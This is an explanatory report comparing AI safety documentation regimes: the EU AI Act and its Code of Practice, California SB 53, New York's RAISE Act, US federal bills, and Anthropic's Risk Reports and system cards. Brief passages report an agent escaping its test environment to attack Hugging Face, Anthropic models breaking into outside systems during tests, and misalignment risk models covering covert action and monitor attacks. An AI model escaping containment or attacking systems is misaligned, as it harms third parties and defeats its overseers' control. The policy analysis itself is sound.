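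Many of these organisations must also write a data protection impact assessment. Under the original wording (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*), the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection one where the two overlap. The EU changed this sentence through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

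In EU law, the amended paragraph of *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* lets an organisation choose whether to cross-refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them into its fundamental rights assessment.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows the new assessment to data protection. Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag suspicious claims. Its data protection assessment might cover what the software stores and who can see it, but not what happens to a family whose payments stop during an appeal. The amended paragraph permits a reference only where the older document already meets the obligation, so citing this one on appeals would break the rule, though a reader would have to open it to notice.

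That may be difficult for the authority that receives the results. The organisation has to send it a completed template, but Article 27 doesn't mention attaching the data protection assessment, so the authority could receive a reference to a document it doesn't have. Commitment 7 avoids this problem for Model Reports by allowing references to information the AI Office already has.

There is still time to fix this, because the rules for the high-risk uses that Article 27 covers now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Before the Omnibus, they would have applied from August 2026.

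### Signatories and drafts

The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are too small for the safety chapter to matter. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* reports that Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, and that the Commission had said it would supervise companies outside the Code more strictly.

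A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. But only signatories have committed to the rules on random samples, changelogs and five-day deadlines, and a non-signatory could propose a document organised quite differently.

The Code went through three drafts. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) acknowledges that it doesn't yet include full references to the Act. In the final version of the chapter, each commitment begins with the articles and recitals it implements, so a reader can trace the duty to write a Model Report to Articles 55 and 56. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the measures in the third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing voluntarily. Because it covers the third draft, it can't show how companies have applied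 the final text.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, require new safeguards and order a company to restrict or recall a model. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards as 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

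Most supervision happens in private. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Private dialogue may well get better answers from companies than a formal investigation would, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the AI Office has ever rejected a reference or questioned a claim that a model was similarly safe.

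The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents AI providers and is more likely to know. The requests followed several incidents in the summer. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

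Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that around ten companies received questions about safety. About twenty others received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, and said that the Commission had enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

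According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the safety questions covered protection against model theft by people or other AI systems, outside evaluators' access, what companies do about the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. A Model Report should already describe the security measures and the evaluators' access. The AI Office may have wanted more detail or been writing to companies that hadn't supplied this information. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

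The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and the requests don't imply that anyone broke the law. The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test models, so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' statements alone (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). The procedure for such tests has been in force since 10 August. It covers how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). If the AI Office can rerun an evaluation, it matters much less whether the company copied the result into its Model Report or referred to it.

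The AI Office also interprets the Code through a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office's position at the taskforce's July meeting was that it would accept "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. Under such a clause, a company judges its model by how much risk it adds to what other available models already pose. This argument depends on evidence about competitors' models, which a company usually knows only from the outside. The "similarly safe" rule is more demanding on this point, because it requires a company to know the reference model well.

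Comparing reports from different companies is harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risk, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Two companies could each report that novices gained 6 points in an uplift trial, even if one gave its comparison group web search and the other gave only textbooks. Both reports could be complete under Commitment 7, but the two numbers would measure gains over different baselines.

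Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies don't have to disclose, as separate decisions, how they define "safe" or when they stop testing. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who have to justify their risk thresholds in the framework, explain in the Model Report why accepting the risk is justified, and keep a record of key decisions. But these explanations can appear in three places and in whatever terms the company prefers. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. If companies used its categories in their Model Reports, the AI Office could compare their reasons for ending tests, though it would still have to judge whether any of them had stopped too soon.

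## Transparency reports under California and New York law

California requires developers to disclose much less about a new model than companies promise to give the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, but the California disclosure is public. The state's law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. When a company releases a model, it must publish a "transparency report", which can be a few paragraphs in a system card.

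### What developers must publish

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

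Section 22757.12 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the developer's website and contact method, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Only the intended uses and restrictions have much to do with safety, and a developer could cover both in a couple of sentences.

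A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harmful manipulation, which EU signatories must always consider, is not on the list.

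"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos to organisations working on cyber defence presumably counts as deployment, because those organisations used the model to protect their own systems.

### The larger-document rule

Large developers were already publishing system cards when the law passed, and they don't have to write a second document. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces the codified section, under which a developer complies if it publishes the information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". The rule applies separately to the basic facts and the risk summaries, so a company could apparently publish them in different documents.

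A system card must still include the summaries themselves, so one that only linked to the uplift trial would fall short. Three sentences would probably be enough, stating that the developer tested whether the model helps novices build biological weapons, that the model stayed below the framework's threshold, and that an outside laboratory reviewed the trial. A reader would learn the conclusion but almost nothing about why it follows. The developer doesn't have to explain its risk model, its safety margin or its reasons for accepting the remaining risk, all of which EU signatories have to write out.

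The law also sets no conditions for references. A summary may point to a full evaluation report without giving the report's version, the model snapshot or the test settings, and the full report may be private. If the system card is long, readers may also have to search for the summaries. Developers could easily fix this with a short table at the front listing each required item and its page.

Every risk summary relies on at least one other document, the company's framework, because the assessments have to follow it. The company must publish the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company could therefore raise a risk threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new threshold on 5 June and publish the new framework on 30 June. For more than three weeks, readers would compare the summary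 with a framework the company had stopped using. They could notice this if the transparency report gave the framework's version and date, but the law doesn't require either.

A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk makes up for some of these omissions. For example, a developer might mislead readers if it cited the uplift trial in its system card as evidence that the chat app gives novices no meaningful help, without mentioning that the testers had web search off. But the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and the developer could argue that this statement qualifies. The ban also doesn't cover a summary that misleads no one but has too little detail to be useful.

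### What counts as "substantially modified"

The law does not define "substantially modified". A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they may have no public test. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement doesn't cover "substantially modified".

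How much depends on the developer's own test is clearest from some hypothetical changes to the chat app.

**A new system prompt.** The developer deletes an instruction that told the model to refuse detailed questions about pathogens. The weights stay the same, so a developer whose test is based only on training wouldn't publish a new report, while one whose test is based on risk might need to if the original assessment counted the instruction as a safeguard. Most prompt changes affect things like tone or formatting and wouldn't require a report under either test. Reporting them all would make the few important ones harder to find.

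The developer connects the model to the remote-controlled laboratory from the previous section. The EU Code would require a full assessment of this version. California's requirements depend on whether the laboratory counts as part of the model. The law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to mean that adding a laboratory modifies the model. But it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and elsewhere refers to harm from a model "in combination with other software", which suggests that the two are separate. The narrower reading, which excludes the laboratory, fits the wording somewhat better, but it would exempt a change that could increase the risk more than months of training.

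**Further training** is the easiest case, since the law treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as "material modifications" for the purpose of counting computing power. But a material modification may not be substantial, and the amount of computing power used is a poor guide to whether it is. A short training run on biology papers could add more dangerous capability than a run fifty times as long on customer-service conversations.

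A more sensible test would be whether a change to prompts, tools or training could reasonably alter any conclusion in the last report's risk summaries. To apply it, a developer would need a record of what each conclusion depends on. To guard against gradual drift, as the FDA's rule for medical devices does, the developer would also have to compare each version with the one it last reported on.

Companies have some reason to keep their tests vague. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, so a precise test gives the state something definite to enforce.

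### Redactions and internal use

A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't specify when the five years start. The developer doesn't have to send the unredacted version to anyone. The EU Code is stricter about retention and what the regulator sees.

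The redaction rules apply only to material that a developer has put into a document and then removed. A developer that blacks out the list of trial tasks has to explain the redaction and keep the list. If it leaves the tasks out of a two-sentence summary, it has redacted nothing and has neither duty. A developer with sensitive evidence can therefore avoid the rules by writing less. An investigator who wanted the full trial report four years later would depend on the developer having kept it.

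The transparency report also covers only deployment, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without publishing one. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The law doesn't provide for the office to request the assessment itself. Only staff with a specific need may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

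Keeping this material confidential makes sense because it could describe weaknesses in a company's security. Confidentiality would also have been a good reason to require more detail, since the usual objection to publishing a full assessment doesn't apply to a restricted filing.

### How the bill changed

An earlier version of the bill would have required something closer to a safety case. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, lists what that version required in a transparency report. Developers would have had to publish the results of their own risk assessments and those of any outside testers they hired. They would also have had to state how long the testers had access to the model, whether the testers were independent, and what limits the developer placed on them.

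If deployment would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to publish its reasons for deploying, how it made the decision, and the limitations of the assessments it relied on. Its safety protocol, the equivalent of today's framework, would have had to describe how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. The final law dropped all of these requirements. It also replaced full results with summaries, and details about outside testers with a summary of the extent of their involvement. The committee had also proposed annual third-party audits starting in 2030, which would have given someone outside the company a reason to examine the evidence, but the final law omits them.

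The July version allowed a developer to reuse an earlier answer if the rationale hadn't materially changed. The committee's summary of that version doesn't mention larger documents, which suggests that lawmakers added the clause about them between mid-July and 29 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill.

The arguments in the committee's analysis concern the bill as a whole. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safety protocols, audits and reasonable safeguards before release. He agreed that safety protocols were necessary, but wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then convened a group of experts, and the committee presents SB 53 as a "light-touch" way of carrying out their recommendations. Letting companies use the system cards they already publish fits this approach, since they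 don't have to write a second document and are probably more likely to comply.

The clause fits less well with the law's own findings. According to them, major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all report consistently enough, and "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is needed. The final law makes reporting mandatory but doesn't standardise it. Two companies can both comply while putting the same information in different places, under different headings and in different amounts of detail.

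### Enforcement

Only California's attorney general can sue over a transparency report. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic facts, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement, or breaking its own framework. Because the law sets no minimum level of detail, an enforcement case about a report's content would most likely concern a missing or misleading summary. A misleading summary would be hard to spot without seeing the evaluation behind it, which the attorney general doesn't automatically receive.

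An employee who knows what the trial found could report the problem to the attorney general. The law protects employees who do so if they reasonably believe their company has violated it and their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymised, aggregated annual report on these disclosures, so readers may not learn which system card was in question. The Federal Trade Commission demands documents from AI companies under separate federal powers.

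California's early choices could matter well beyond the state. Ziosi identifies how detailed frameworks should be as one of the main questions in implementing the law, and argues that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models. More detailed frameworks would help readers of transparency reports, because the framework contains the thresholds behind the reports' summaries and the test for a substantial modification.

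### New York's RAISE Act

According to Ziosi, SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The announcement from Hochul's office set out the main differences. Developers must report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports.

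The new office may affect the documents more than the higher penalties do. California relies on the attorney general, who has many other laws to enforce, and on an emergency agency that receives incident reports and confidential summaries. Specialists who read the same companies' disclosures every year would be more likely to notice when a summary has dropped a caveat or a framework has changed between two releases.

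### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to file safety documents for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

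| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer would provide | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July; its Democratic co-author is revising it | A published safety framework, transparency reports before deployment, and incident reports (July version) | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | A model for approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
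| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft released on 2 December | A safety framework, incident reports, and access for government evaluators | Government evaluators inside the company |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House referred it to two committees. Trahan has since reworked the bill. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the new version existed as a section-by-section summary dated 19 November, without bill text. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

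The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy. Its draft text came out on 2 December, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers.

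The paperwork requirements in the July version of the FRONTIER Act are the best known. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. One supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* describes transparency reports that developers would file before deployment.

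For the largest developers, the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) goes well beyond SB 53. It defines an "assessment" as a review by a licensed verification organisation of, among other things, whether a developer's framework and governance are adequate. If such a reviewer could read the company's evaluations, a short public summary would be less of a problem.

The bill could also bring California's definition problem into federal law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), computing power used in any later "substantial modification" would count towards the threshold for a frontier model. Developers would need to know what makes a modification substantial before they could tell whether a model was covered.

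Neither the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors' statement in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) addresses whether a developer's filing would have to stand alone. Another House bill, H.R. 8094, addresses this. Under the text published by GovInfo, the US government's document service, a federal commission would decide what information companies must publish, and its rules would have to let them comply through a larger document. The bill's wording for this option is nearly the same as that of California's clause.

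Whether a filing needs to be self-contained should probably depend on who reads it. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. They could read a cited evaluation report or rerun the test, so references would do little harm. A self-contained argument matters more in a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, because officials would be approving a particular model based on particular claims. If a developer later changed the model, the officials would have to know which of those claims their approval had relied on.

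Federal law could also affect the state reports. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise supported that version, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. According to Trahan's November summary, the federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Deciding which laws are more protective could be hard if, for example, a federal rule required more detailed test results than SB 53 but covered fewer developers.

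Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Outside review may come sooner, as they report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

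## Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports and per-model system cards

Anthropic publishes its assessments of catastrophic risk on two schedules. Every three to six months, a Risk Report assesses the company's models together. A system card accompanies each new model and explains how that model changes the last Risk Report's analysis. To follow the argument about one model, a reader may need the card, the Risk Report and anything Anthropic has published in between. Anthropic began this arrangement in February 2026. In August, it raised its rating for one of the main risks after several system cards had repeated the old rating, so readers can already examine how well the cross-references worked.

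### From Capability Reports to Risk Reports

Risk Reports are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework. The October 2024 version divided similar material between a Capability Report, which collected the evidence on what a model could do, and a Safeguards Report, which covered the measures meant to contain it. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it wanted to give decision makers a more complete picture of the risk and make it easier to get feedback. The 2024 revision also borrowed from safety cases by requiring Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from the policy's danger thresholds, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

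Neither report was enough to judge the risk, because a model with alarming capabilities can pose little risk behind strong filters. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, it described a Safeguards Report from May 2025 as a "proto-Risk Report" that had helped staff understand the risks and helped the company explain them publicly. A full Risk Report also has to show how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, and how much overall risk remains. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), another forerunner, had something like a coverage date. It relied largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, when the company finished the main draft for its reviewers, and included some later edits.

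The thresholds had also turned out to be hard to apply. According to Anthropic, its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. If an uplift trial takes longer than the gap between models, its results apply to an old model, and someone has to argue that they still hold for the new one.

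Outsiders also depend more on Anthropic's explanations than they used to. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 no longer makes that promise regardless of what competitors do, because Anthropic thinks that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace. Instead, a Risk Report must explain whether and why the models' benefits justify their risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the new reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

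### What a Risk Report must cover, and when

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. It requires every Risk Report to have a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers all models publicly available on that date. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic concludes before publication that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those in an earlier Risk Report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. A report may mention events after the coverage date, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that this information is complete.

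Six months can pass between Risk Reports, so the newest complete account of the company's models can be about seven months old by the time the next one comes out. System cards fill the gap, but the policy has far fewer rules for them. It has no list of required contents for system cards, while a Risk Report must include the threats, the evidence for each model, the safeguards, the remaining risk and any changes in practice since the last report.

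When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model without waiting for the next Risk Report. For an internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model significantly increases the risk from misalignment or automated research. A slow internal assessment therefore postpones the deadline, much as a slow approval process does under the EU Code.

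The policy doesn't define "significantly", and its baseline moves because an analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic treats a gain of 5 points on a capability index as significant, then releases four models that each score 3 points higher than the one before. None of them triggers an off-cycle analysis, although the fourth is 12 points above the strongest model in the last Risk Report. Unlike the FDA's rules for medical devices, Anthropic's policy has no fixed baseline. It only limits how long small gains can accumulate, because Anthropic must publish a new Risk Report within six months.

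Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group to avoid repetition, as long as it justifies the grouping. It did this in the February report, arguing that the risk of automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that claim. Such a grouping assumes that the models can be ranked by capability, but the Opus 5 card shows that a newer model can do better on some tests and still be worse at the work that matters for the risk.

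The redaction rules effectively include a test of whether a Risk Report is self-contained. Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly. A report counts as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Anthropic must then commission a public review by outsiders who can read the redacted parts, but only if the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

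It's a good test, but Anthropic applies it narrowly. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps oversee the company) decides whether a report meets it. The test also covers only redactions. If a public report relied on a private document for a crucial result, the test wouldn't apply, even though readers would be as unable to judge the conclusion as if the result had been redacted.

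### The reasons in the changelog

Before July, a Risk Report had to describe Anthropic's models as they stood at publication. Anthropic says it introduced the coverage date because it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards and wants them to stay useful for several months, which is hard if the writers have to add recent changes at short notice. This is reasonable, since a report that took weeks to review could otherwise never be complete. However, a model can now come out after the coverage date and before publication, as Opus 5 soon did.

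The old wording remained in at least two places after the change. The introduction to version 3.4 still describes Risk Reports as covering the models "at the time of publication", eight pages before the section that introduces the coverage date. The same phrase appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out 16 days after the rule changed. These errors are unlikely to cause harm, but they are clear examples of a copied sentence going out of date, first within one document and then across two.

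Version 3.4 also requires that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received it. According to the changelog, some information is both important to the assessment and sensitive enough to restrict, especially as the company grows. Another change lets different outside reviewers read different sections, as long as each section has at least one reviewer. This makes it easier to find qualified reviewers, but they could all miss a weakness in how the sections fit together.

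Other entries contain much less explanation. In the entry for version 3.3, Anthropic says it refined its approach to off-cycle updates but does not describe the refinement or give a reason. In the entry for version 3.0, the largest revision, it mentions a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere. Readers can see what changed in most of the smaller revisions because the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026) has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3. Anthropic also explains there that it made version 3.1 because readers had pointed out unclear language.

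### The two Risk Reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. The report is about 102 pages long and has one appendix that lists every Claude model by release date and another that describes the company's levels of protection. Otherwise, every system card would have to include this kind of information. A third appendix is redacted in the public version, but the table of contents marks its place.

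The second Risk Report came out on 14 August, just under six months later. It has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its coverage date is 15 July, so Anthropic used the full 30 days the new rule allows. The report deals with three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, notes that only the part on misalignment has a formal structure.

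That part is close to a safety case. As Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it, Anthropic first defines its terms and then divides misalignment into three types. One is misalignment that the company already knows about. Another is unknown but pervasive, meaning that it would affect the model's behaviour over a broad range of inputs. The last is unknown and appears only in particular contexts. For each type, the report multiplies the probability that it occurs (*p*), the harm to expect if it does (*h*) and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent (*u*). The total risk is the sum:

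risk = *p*₁*h*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*u*₃

Numbered claims then address the factors. One claim, about *p*₂, is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another, about *u*₃, is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The report also describes how the claims depend on one another. For instance, if Anthropic is wrong that its models lack strong abilities to act covertly, several other claims fail too.

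Zvi accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that it is useful, since nobody can measure the factors. That would be a reasonable objection if Anthropic calculated a number from the formula, but it doesn't. The formula still helps readers see which claim a piece of evidence supports, and the list of dependencies shows where to look for a weak point. Zvi's more damaging objection is to the claim that Anthropic has considered enough ways for a model to do harm. The report lists eight, and Zvi argues that a developer can't rule out everything else by dealing with eight scenarios it thought of itself. In the first section's terms, Anthropic is claiming that its list of risks is complete, and evidence about the listed risks can't establish that.

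A Risk Report can also contain facts that wouldn't fit in any system card. The August report describes an internal model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so it has no release for a system card to accompany. Other disclosures concern the company as a whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, longer than the gap between most of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic wrote only system cards, it would have to put such a disclosure in one of them or repeat it in several.

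The word "significantly" is also hard to apply to Model 2. It scored only 1.5 points higher than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on Anthropic's index of general capability, which Zvi equates to about a month of progress. But it was a good deal more capable at the work the policy is concerned with, scoring 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers.

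### One rating, February to September

Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models in words. In February it rated the risk "very low". Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered only Opus 4.6 and came out two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy, rated it "very low but not negligible".

The next document was Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview dated 7 April. It estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed, then applies both estimates to six routes to harm. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It relied less than before on the good record of earlier models, because Mythos Preview was a larger step up in capability than previous releases. This is the right way to treat a predecessor's record, whereas the Nimrod safety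 case relied too much on the aircraft's 30 years of flying.

Three days later, Anthropic corrected the update. One correction clarified that testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. Anyone who had already cited the original sentence would have been relying on a claim that was too broad.

Anthropic then released several models whose cards drew their conclusions partly by comparison. For example, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, followed on 9 June. Its executive summary rated the alignment risk "low", but Section 2.4 rated it "very low". The changelog in the corrected copy lists a revision on 11 June, which left the mismatch in place, and another on 25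 June, which changed the summary to match the body (Anthropic, 2026).

For 16 days, people who read only the summary got a worse rating than people who read Section 2.4. The contradiction was within the card itself, so putting everything in one document wouldn't have prevented it. The card has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's archived record, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and a document that long can contradict itself without anyone noticing for a while. It would have been safer to state the rating once and draw the summary's rating from that statement, as NOPSEMA advises for descriptions of control measures.

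Anthropic handled the correction well. It dated the change, quoted the old and new wording, and named the section that the summary had to match. A reader with both copies can see that the company fixed a mistake in the text and did not reassess the model.

The next cards kept the corrected rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, rates alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The Opus 5 card, dated 24 July, reports that the overall assessment is unchanged from the Mythos Preview update and the Fable 5 card.

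Three weeks later, the August Risk Report moved the rating to "low". According to Zvi, the numbered claims alone would have supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, adopts "low" and attributes it in one sentence to incidents the company had disclosed involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It names and links to the August 2026 Risk Report.

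| Document | Date in 2026 | Length in pages | Risk from misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Risk Report | February | About 102 | Very low |
| Mythos Preview update | 7 April | About 59 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | 9 June | 319 | Very low, but "low" in the summary until 25 June |
| Opus 5 card | 24 July | About 193 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
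| Second Risk Report | 14 August | 186 | Low |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | 1 September | About 210 | Low |

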